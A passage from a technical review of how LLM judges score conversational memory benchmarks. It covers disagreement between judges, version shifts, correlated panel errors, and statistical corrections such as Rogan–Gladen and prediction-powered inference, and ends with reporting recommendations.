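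### Four judges, one winner

Liu's method replaces old parts of a conversation with a few keywords and lets the answerer retrieve the full text when needed. The four judges scored answers produced with this method and two alternatives on 100 LoCoMo questions. One alternative keeps only 60 turns of the conversation, and the other searches by keyword (BM25).

| Judge, from most lenient to strictest | Liu's method | 60 turns | Keyword search |
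|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.23 | 2.11 | 1.98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.11 | 1.83 | 1.79 |
| GLM-5 | 1.84 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.87 | 1.50 | 1.39 |

All four judges ranked the new method first, but its lead over the 60-turn version ranges from 0.12 with DeepSeek to 0.37 with Haiku. When Liu averaged the four judges' scores, the lead was 0.27 (p = 0.047). Using four judges doesn't make up for having only 100 questions, because a different set of questions could still give a different result. The scores are also all low, with even the new method averaging about 2 out of 5.

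A larger test comes from Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Look and What to Use*, who introduce the memory system MemLoc. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers for every system, and four judges scored them on LongMemEval:

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemLoc | 68.4% | 69.6% | 70.0% | 66.8% |
| MemGAS | 60.2% | 60.8% | 60.0% | 58.2% |
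| MemSkill | 59.1% | 55.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Memory-R1 | 45.6% | 41.2% | 41.8% | 41.2% |
| MemoryAgent | 42.8% | 41.8% | 43.4% | 39.8% |
| Mem0 | 42.0% | 39.8% | 40.4% | 38.4% |
| MemoryTree | 41.4% | 42.6% | 43.2% | 40.4% |

MemLoc's lead over MemGAS is between 8 and 10 points with every judge, which is strong evidence that the lead doesn't depend on using GPT-4o as the judge. The top three systems also keep their order, but the order changes further down the ranking. Memory-R1 leads MemoryTree by 4.2 points with GPT-4o but trails it by 1.4 with GPT-5.

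Even when the same system stays ahead, the size of its lead can depend on the judge. MemLoc beats Memory-R1 by 22.8 points with GPT-4o as judge and by 28.4 with GPT-5, because MemLoc's score rises by 1.2 points while Memory-R1's falls by 4.4. A general difference in strictness would normally move both scores in the same direction. GPT-4o must have accepted some of Memory-R1's answers that GPT-5 rejected, a net difference of about 22 out of 500, with no such net loss for MemLoc.

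Wang and colleagues also had two people grade all 500 responses, with a third settling disagreements. They report that the human results were consistent with the judges' and that the two annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.92. They don't give a human score for each system, so readers can't tell which judge came closest to the human graders on the size of the leads.

### When one model writes the memories and judges the answers

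A judge model can also be part of the memory system it evaluates. *Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o mini both to judge the answers and to write the memories for every system that needs a language model to do so. Qwen and Gemma models answer the questions.

The judge sees only the question, the gold answer and the response, so it can't directly recognize its own memories. But an answerer often reuses the wording of what it reads, so some of GPT-4o mini's phrasing could reach the judge through the response. This might help a system that has GPT-4o mini rewrite everything, but it doesn't help one that stores the raw conversation.

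Such an effect would matter most in close comparisons. With Qwen3-32B as the answerer, a graph-based memory built by GPT-4o mini scored 68.3% on LoCoMo, and reading the full conversation scored 66.9%. Huang and colleagues' scores can vary by up to two points between repeated runs, so this lead is too small to trust even without judge bias. On the same benchmark, the graph scored ten points higher than plain similarity search, and a slight bias toward familiar phrasing is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

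Huang and colleagues had four judges re-grade 595 answers, about half of which GPT-4o mini had originally marked correct:

| Judge | Agreement with the original verdicts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, asked again | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 92.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 91.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 83.6% |

In the first row, GPT-4o mini's verdict changed on about 4% of the answers when it was run again, although its temperature was set to 0 in the main evaluation. Some of the disagreement in the other rows is probably the same kind of noise.

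Agreement among all four judges also depended on the benchmark. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.89 on LongMemEval but 0.68 on LoCoMo. The prompts may partly explain the difference. On LongMemEval, the judges used that benchmark's separate rules for different question types, while on LoCoMo they used Mem0's generous prompt, which leaves more to interpretation. The LoCoMo run also included the adversarial questions, which Mem0's prompt was not written for. The benchmarks' questions differ too, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the prompt.

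Huang and colleagues acknowledge two gaps in this check. All the judges are OpenAI models, so they may share a preference for GPT-4o mini's phrasing. The team also did not recalculate the ranking of memory systems, because it had chosen the sample to balance right and wrong verdicts, not to represent each system. As with *AMA-Bench*'s comparison of judges, high agreement doesn't show whether the remaining disagreements favour one system.

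### Replacing the judge with people

The audit in *LazyMem* can show what happens when people overrule the judge. *LazyMem* tests two versions of its memory system, one with a trained 4-billion-parameter model and the other with an untrained 32-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both on 314 LoCoMo questions and 100 LongMemEval questions. Before analysing the failures, annotators removed those caused by a judge error or a wrong gold answer.

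| Benchmark and version | Judged accuracy | Failures according to the judge | Failures left after human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, 4 billion | 68% | About 100 | 60 |
| LoCoMo, 32 billion | 69% | About 97 | 62 |
| LongMemEval, 4 billion | 85% | 15 | 15 |
| LongMemEval, 32 billion | 93% | 7 | 7 |

On LoCoMo, more than a third of the apparent failures were not failures of the memory system. The larger version's one-point lead also disappears, since it has two more confirmed failures than the smaller one. Neither the original lead nor this difference of two questions out of 314 is evidence that one version is better.

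On LongMemEval, every answer the judge had rejected was still counted as wrong, and the larger version kept its eight-point lead. But the full audit found that the judge had also accepted some wrong answers on this benchmark, which the table omits because it covers only rejected answers.

### Does a newer judge give better verdicts?

Teams also replace a judge because a newer model has come out or the old one is no longer available. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested two kinds of upgrade on general judging tasks: a larger model (Qwen3, from 1.7 billion up to 32 billion parameters) and a later release (MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7).

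Of 18 comparisons between a judge and the next one up, across four datasets, only two showed an improvement that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Both were between the 1.7-billion-parameter and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, the larger of these models raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. None of the MiniMax upgrades made a reliable difference.

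On the dataset closest to memory judging, where the judge grades single answers to technical questions, the largest Qwen3 model matched the human label 53% of the time and the smallest 60%. With only 200 examples, the confidence intervals overlap, so the larger model may not be worse, but there is no sign that it is better. The best judge also varied from one dataset to another, so a high rank on a general judging test is a weak reason to choose a model as a memory judge.

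An upgrade can do more than make a judge slightly stricter or more lenient. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score machine-learning research proposals. They describe three things that can go wrong:

- **The scale moves.** Qwen 3.6 gave higher scores than Qwen 3.5, by about 0.3 standard deviations. A correction could mostly fix such a shift if the order of the proposals stayed the same.
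- **The order changes.** Some proposals swap places. No adjustment of the old scores can recover the new order, because two proposals with the same old score may have different new ones.
- **The judge stops distinguishing.** Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. As a result, 59% of the top 30% changed.

In the Mistral failure, the new version still wrote a different, relevant explanation for each proposal, so a team that checked only whether the explanations made sense would have missed the problem. The new version also distinguished good proposals from flawed ones when asked to list defects instead of giving a score. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in its scores, and the same version worked normally on code reviews, so the problem came from the combination of this model, task and prompt.

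A memory judge with two verdicts has no rating scale to collapse, but it could fail in a similar way by accepting nearly every answer. To catch such problems, Zhang and Yang propose running about 200 test calls on items of known quality before a new judge scores anything important. Chanhnourack's control answers are a similar but smaller check for memory benchmarks.

### Why more judges add less than expected

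A majority vote of several judges is more reliable than a single judge when the judges make different mistakes. Three independent judges that are each right 80% of the time give a correct majority about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

A standard formula estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth, given the number of judges k and the average correlation between their errors, ρ:

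effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18, independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item. A unanimous verdict from the panel is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent judges.

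Asking the same judge repeatedly adds even less. Yang and colleagues found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by Qwen3 judges on LLMBar. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes give about as much information as 1.04 independent votes. Predictions that assumed independent votes missed the panels' real accuracy on LLMBar by a median of 7.8 points, while predictions that allowed for correlation missed by 0.8. The smallest Qwen3 judge also gained little from repeated votes: it was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This is weaker evidence of the effect of correlation, because the judge was wrong more often than right, so five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%.

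Repeated votes can reduce the effect of random changes, such as the 4% of verdicts that GPT-4o mini changed when asked again, but they can't correct an error that the judge makes every time.

Mixing model families should help more, but Yang and colleagues found that mixed panels also did worse than independent judges would. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that panels were not clearly more accurate than their best member on any of its datasets. It also found that the middle verdict of three language models repeated 82 of 83 high-confidence errors made by Jev, a specialised judging model. This agreement is a reason to check the human labels, some of which may be wrong.

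Judges on a memory benchmark panel can also make the same mistakes because they usually receive the same prompt and gold answer. If a rule in the prompt is too generous, or the gold answer is wrong, as it is for the day of Melanie's charity race, every judge on the panel may score an answer incorrectly.

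## How should a judged score be corrected and reported?

Adding more judges can't remove an error they all make, but people can measure that error by grading a sample of the answers themselves. Once they know how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, they can estimate the true accuracy from the judged accuracy. The estimate is only as reliable as the human-graded sample, which is often small.

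### The correction

Write s for the share of right answers that the judge accepts, which is 1 − r in the earlier formula. With t as the true accuracy and a as the false accept rate, that formula becomes:

judged accuracy = t × s + (1 − t) × a

Solving for t gives:

t = (judged accuracy − a) / (s − a)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from 1978, which uses the results of an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language model judges.

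In the *REMem* sample, the judge accepted 69 of 71 right answers and 5 of 29 wrong ones, so s is 0.972 and a is 0.172. Here is what the formula does to two invented scores:

| | Stronger system | Weaker system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged accuracy | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Corrected accuracy | 91.0% | 53.5% | 37.5 points |

Judge error had therefore made the measured gap 7.5 points too small. With these error rates, false accepts and false rejects cancel when a system is right about 86% of the time. The judge overstates accuracy for systems below that level and understates it for systems above.

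The formula can also give impossible results. A judged accuracy of 15% would become about −3%, which means either that the error rates don't apply to that system or that the score fell below the false accept rate by chance.

### How uncertain is a corrected score?

The 95% interval for the false accept rate runs from 8% to 35%. Across that range, the weaker system's corrected accuracy falls from 58% to 40%, while the stronger system's falls only from 92% to 88%.

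Lee and colleagues give an interval that also allows for chance in the true accept rate and in the choice of test questions. For 1,540 questions and the *REMem* sample, their formula gives about 42% to 61% for the weaker system and 86% to 98% for the stronger one. Taking the judge's verdicts as true would give the weaker system a score of 60%, plus or minus 2.4 points.

Running the judge on more answers would barely narrow the corrected interval, because nearly 80% of the variance in the weaker system's corrected score comes from having only 29 wrong answers in the human-labeled sample. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing up the labels, about 60 of the 100 labeled answers should be wrong for a system judged at 60%, and about 20 for a system judged at 90%. The team can't use the judge's rejections to find these wrong answers, because grading only rejected answers would make the measured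 false accept rate zero.

A team with 100 human grades could instead use them all on the system's own answers and ignore the judge. For a system that is right about 53% of the time, the margin of error would be about 10 points either way, no worse than the corrected interval above. Lee and colleagues worked out when correction does better than this direct grading, assuming the judge can grade an unlimited number of answers. A judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be right at least 85% of the time for correction to do better. When both of the judge's error rates are near 7%, as in the *AMA-Bench* check, correction does better for systems between about 10% and 90% accurate.

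None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, but GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval. Judging is easier in memory benchmarks because the judge has a gold answer, so correction should be worthwhile more often.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach skips the two error rates and estimates only how far the judge's average is from the human average. This is prediction-powered inference (PPI). People grade a random sample of a system's answers, and the team subtracts the judge's average excess in that sample from the judged accuracy on the rest:

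estimate = judged accuracy on the rest − (judged accuracy in the sample − human accuracy in the sample)

Suppose the 100 answers in the *REMem* sample all came from one system, and the judge accepted 75% of that system's answers to the other 1,440 questions. The judge accepted 74% of the sample and people accepted 71%, so the corrected score is 75 − 3 = 72%.

A refinement called PPI++ puts a weight λ on the judge's contribution:

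estimate = human accuracy in the sample + λ × (judged accuracy on the rest − judged accuracy in the sample)

When λ is 1, this is ordinary PPI. If the judge's verdicts are useless, the best λ is 0 and only the human grades count. In this example the best λ is about 0.8. The margins below follow from the variance formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*:

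| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades alone | 71% | ±8.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 72% | ±6.5 points |
| PPI | 72% | ±5.6 points |
| PPI++ | 72% | ±5.3 points |

Chen and colleagues prove that PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. In this example, 100 human grades combined with the judge's scores give about as much precision as 280 human grades alone.

PPI requires the human-graded sample to be drawn at random from the answers being corrected. If a team subtracted the 3-point excess found in this sample from another system's score of 90%, it would get 87%, although at the same error rates that system's true accuracy is 91%. Rogan–Gladen works in this case because it requires only that the two error rates stay the same, even if the share of right answers changes, so Lee and colleagues prefer it when a team reuses old human grades. A team that can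 grade a fresh sample from each system will usually do better with PPI++.

Random sampling also rules out choosing answers to grade because they look suspicious. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of these methods assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results, although some newer versions let the team choose what to label next based on those results.

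### Why one correction for every system can mislead

Measuring the judge's error rates once and applying them to every memory system can't repair a wrong ranking. This shared correction divides every gap between systems' scores by the same number, s − a, which keeps the order the same and makes any wrong lead bigger.

Take the earlier example of a judge that accepts every right answer, 10% of system A's wrong answers and 40% of system B's:

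| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| Judged accuracy | 82% | 85% |
| Corrected with a shared false accept rate of 25% | 76% | 80% |
| Corrected with each system's own rate | 80% | 75% |

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same failure in real data. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

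The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The difference s − a, known as Youden's J, was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. It was 0.80 in the *REMem* sample, so distortions this large should be rare in memory benchmarks.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, and the difference in J with its interval. A difference near zero doesn't guarantee that a shared correction will compare the systems accurately. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

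### Testing a lead on the same questions

A significance test on a judge's raw verdicts assumes they are correct. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) showed in simulations that such tests too often found differences that didn't exist. With yes-or-no verdicts, a higher kappa made these false positives less common but didn't eliminate them. Adding questions doesn't help, because it reduces random error but not bias, so a difference caused by bias looks more significant.

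The remedy is to have people grade both systems' answers to the same random set of questions, then use those grades to correct the difference between the systems' scores directly. Arawjo's free Python package, evalstats, does this with a version of PPI for paired comparisons. It requires at least 15 human labels to report a corrected result, but a sensible target would be higher.

Even with a perfect judge, scores would have sampling error because the number of questions is limited. LoCoMo's smallest category has 96 questions, so a score near 50% has a 95% Wilson confidence interval of about 10 points either way. If a reader has only two separate scores near 50% in this category, the gap between them must be at least 14 points to be statistically significant.

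Two systems can be compared more precisely when they answer the same questions. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood, 2026) tested a memory system that stores extracted facts against one that searches the transcript. Both systems used the same answerer and judge, and they ran back to back on each question. In the 96-question category, the fact-based system scored 57.3% (Wilson interval 47.3% to 66.7%) and the transcript search scored 44.8% (35.2% to 54.7%). The intervals overlap, and a test that ignored the pairing would give p = 0.08.

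The two systems agreed on 78 of the 96 questions. Of the other 18, the fact-based system won 15. If each system were equally likely to win each of those 18, a split at least this uneven in either direction would have a probability of 0.0075, which is the p-value from McNemar's test.

The result is weaker than it looks because the paper's main table has seven such tests. Multiplying the p-value by seven, the simplest correction, gives 0.053. The system's 25.5-point lead on temporal questions, with 101 wins and 19 losses, would remain significant after any reasonable correction.

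Edogun and colleagues also calculate the smallest lead their design can detect, assuming that the systems differ on a quarter of the questions. Their formula gives the lead that just reaches significance, but a true lead of that size would be missed about half the time. The last column shows what a test needs for an 80% chance of success:

| Questions | Lead that just reaches p = 0.05 | True lead with an 80% chance of detection |
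|---|---|---|
| 96 | 10.0 points | 14.3 points |
| 500 | 4.4 points | 6.3 points |
| 1,540 | 2.5 points | 3.6 points |

Many published leads on LoCoMo are smaller than this. RAW-RAG's 0.65-point lead over EverMemOS is one.

### LoCoMo has only ten conversations

These calculations treat every question as independent, but LoCoMo's questions aren't, because about 150 scored questions share each conversation. A memory system that mishandles one speaker's way of mentioning dates can get a whole group of questions wrong. In Edogun and colleagues' test, the fact-based system's accuracy ranged from 56% to 73% across conversations.

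Even a small correlation within groups of questions can widen the margin of error. With equal groups of m questions and a correlation of ρ within each group, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. With 154 questions per group and a correlation of 0.01, the variance is about 2.5 times as large and the margin of error 1.6 times as wide. The 2.5-point threshold in the table would become 4 points.

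*MemSIF* (2026) deals with this by resampling whole conversations. It draws ten conversations with replacement from the original ten, so some can repeat and others can be left out, and then calculates the lead over a rival system. It repeats this 10,000 times and uses the middle 95% of the leads as the interval. For LongMemEval, where every question has its own history, it resamples single questions instead. In *DMV-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of visual memory, resampling whole groups made one interval about seven times wider.

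The approach can change a conclusion. *MINDSET* (2026) beat the memory system LightMem by 2.6 points of F1 on LoCoMo, with 175 wins and 145 losses. The confidence interval that accounted for grouping by conversation ran from −1.2 to +6.4 points, so the lead was not significant.

### Why repeated runs don't replace more questions

Many papers run an evaluation several times and report the standard deviation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates two kinds of noise that such a figure can confuse. One comes from the choice of questions and the other from random variation in the answers. With n questions and K runs:

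variance of the score = (variance between questions) / n + (variance between runs) / (n × K)

More runs shrink only the second term, the variation between runs. Mem0's score barely varied over ten runs, but with 1,540 questions, the choice of questions alone gives a margin of about 2.4 points either way. Allowing for the fact that the questions come from only ten conversations would probably widen it.

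Repeats are still useful when two systems answer the same questions, because much of the remaining noise can then come from the answers. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming questions, averaging over runs reduced the error of a paired comparison from about 4 points to between 1 and 2. Repeats can also reveal changes over time, as when Edogun and colleagues repeated a category comparison a week later and the result had changed by 4 points.

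Chanhnourack measured the judge's noise separately from the answerer's. Two full runs of one LongMemEval setup scored 479 and 475 out of 500. When the judge graded the first run's answers again, three verdicts changed and the score fell to 478, the published score of a rival system, Chronos. A one-question lead at the top of a leaderboard therefore doesn't show that one system is better than another.

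### What a report should disclose

Reports often omit the details needed to check any of this. According to Arawjo, only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their evaluations. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older kinds of benchmark averaged 0.66. One person did all the scoring. Neither finding is specific to memory benchmarks, but published memory scores have similar gaps.

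For a memory score to be comparable with others, the report needs at least these details:

- The judge's exact version and settings. *Cognis* describes its LoCoMo judge as "GPT-4" with a scale of 0 to 100, which could mean several models. *EnSIMem* (2026) gives the temperature, seed and prompt, and also checks its scores with a second judge. Chanhnourack names a dated version of GPT-4o, though even that doesn't make verdicts fully repeatable. The judge accepted one answer in the original run and rejected it in all three later gradings with the same version and prompt.
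- The full prompt and any schema, preferably with one complete input as the judge received it. Chanhnourack compared his prompts with LongMemEval's originals and found that his knowledge-update prompt had two extra sentences. Using the original changed the verdict on one of 72 answers in the first run, enough to matter at the top of the leaderboard.
- The answerer and its prompt. With identical retrieved text, Chanhnourack's scores ranged from 93 to 479 out of 500 depending on the model that read it and how he ran it. *Eywa* (2026) lists the models that write the memories, answer the questions and judge the answers separately, which makes such differences easy to see.
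- The number of failed or unreadable verdicts, and whether they count as wrong. One of Chanhnourack's early results is 452 out of 499, because one question never got an answer.
- Which questions count. *Mem++* (2026) scores its own system on LongMemEval's 470 answerable questions, but the published baselines cover all 500. In Chanhnourack's tests, leaving out the other 30 would raise Kimi K3 from 93.0% to 94.5% and lower DeepSeek V4 Pro from 87.2% to 86.6%.
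- How the score averages the questions. Mastra's published 94.87% on LongMemEval is an average of category scores. By Chanhnourack's count, its system got 468 of 500 questions right, or 93.6%.
- The human-checked sample, including how the team chose it and the four counts of right and wrong answers that the judge accepted and rejected, separately for each system.

Giving the number of questions next to each category name prevents confusion, because papers name LoCoMo's categories differently. Edogun and colleagues call the 96-question category "multi-hop", while other papers call it "open-domain" and use "multi-hop" for a category of 282 questions.

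Their treatment of the adversarial questions shows why a report should also include the gold answers. Their system leads by 6.8 points on four categories, but with the adversarial questions included, the lead falls to 2.0 points and is no longer significant. They graded those questions against ordinary answers such as "self-care is important", although the right response to an adversarial question should be to decline. Their test may therefore have given credit for answering when the system should have declined.

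The most useful thing to publish is a file with every question, answer and verdict. Chanhnourack couldn't run a paired test against Chronos because he didn't have its verdicts on individual questions. Edogun and colleagues released both systems' answers to every question, so anyone can recalculate their results, or correct them by grading a sample by hand.
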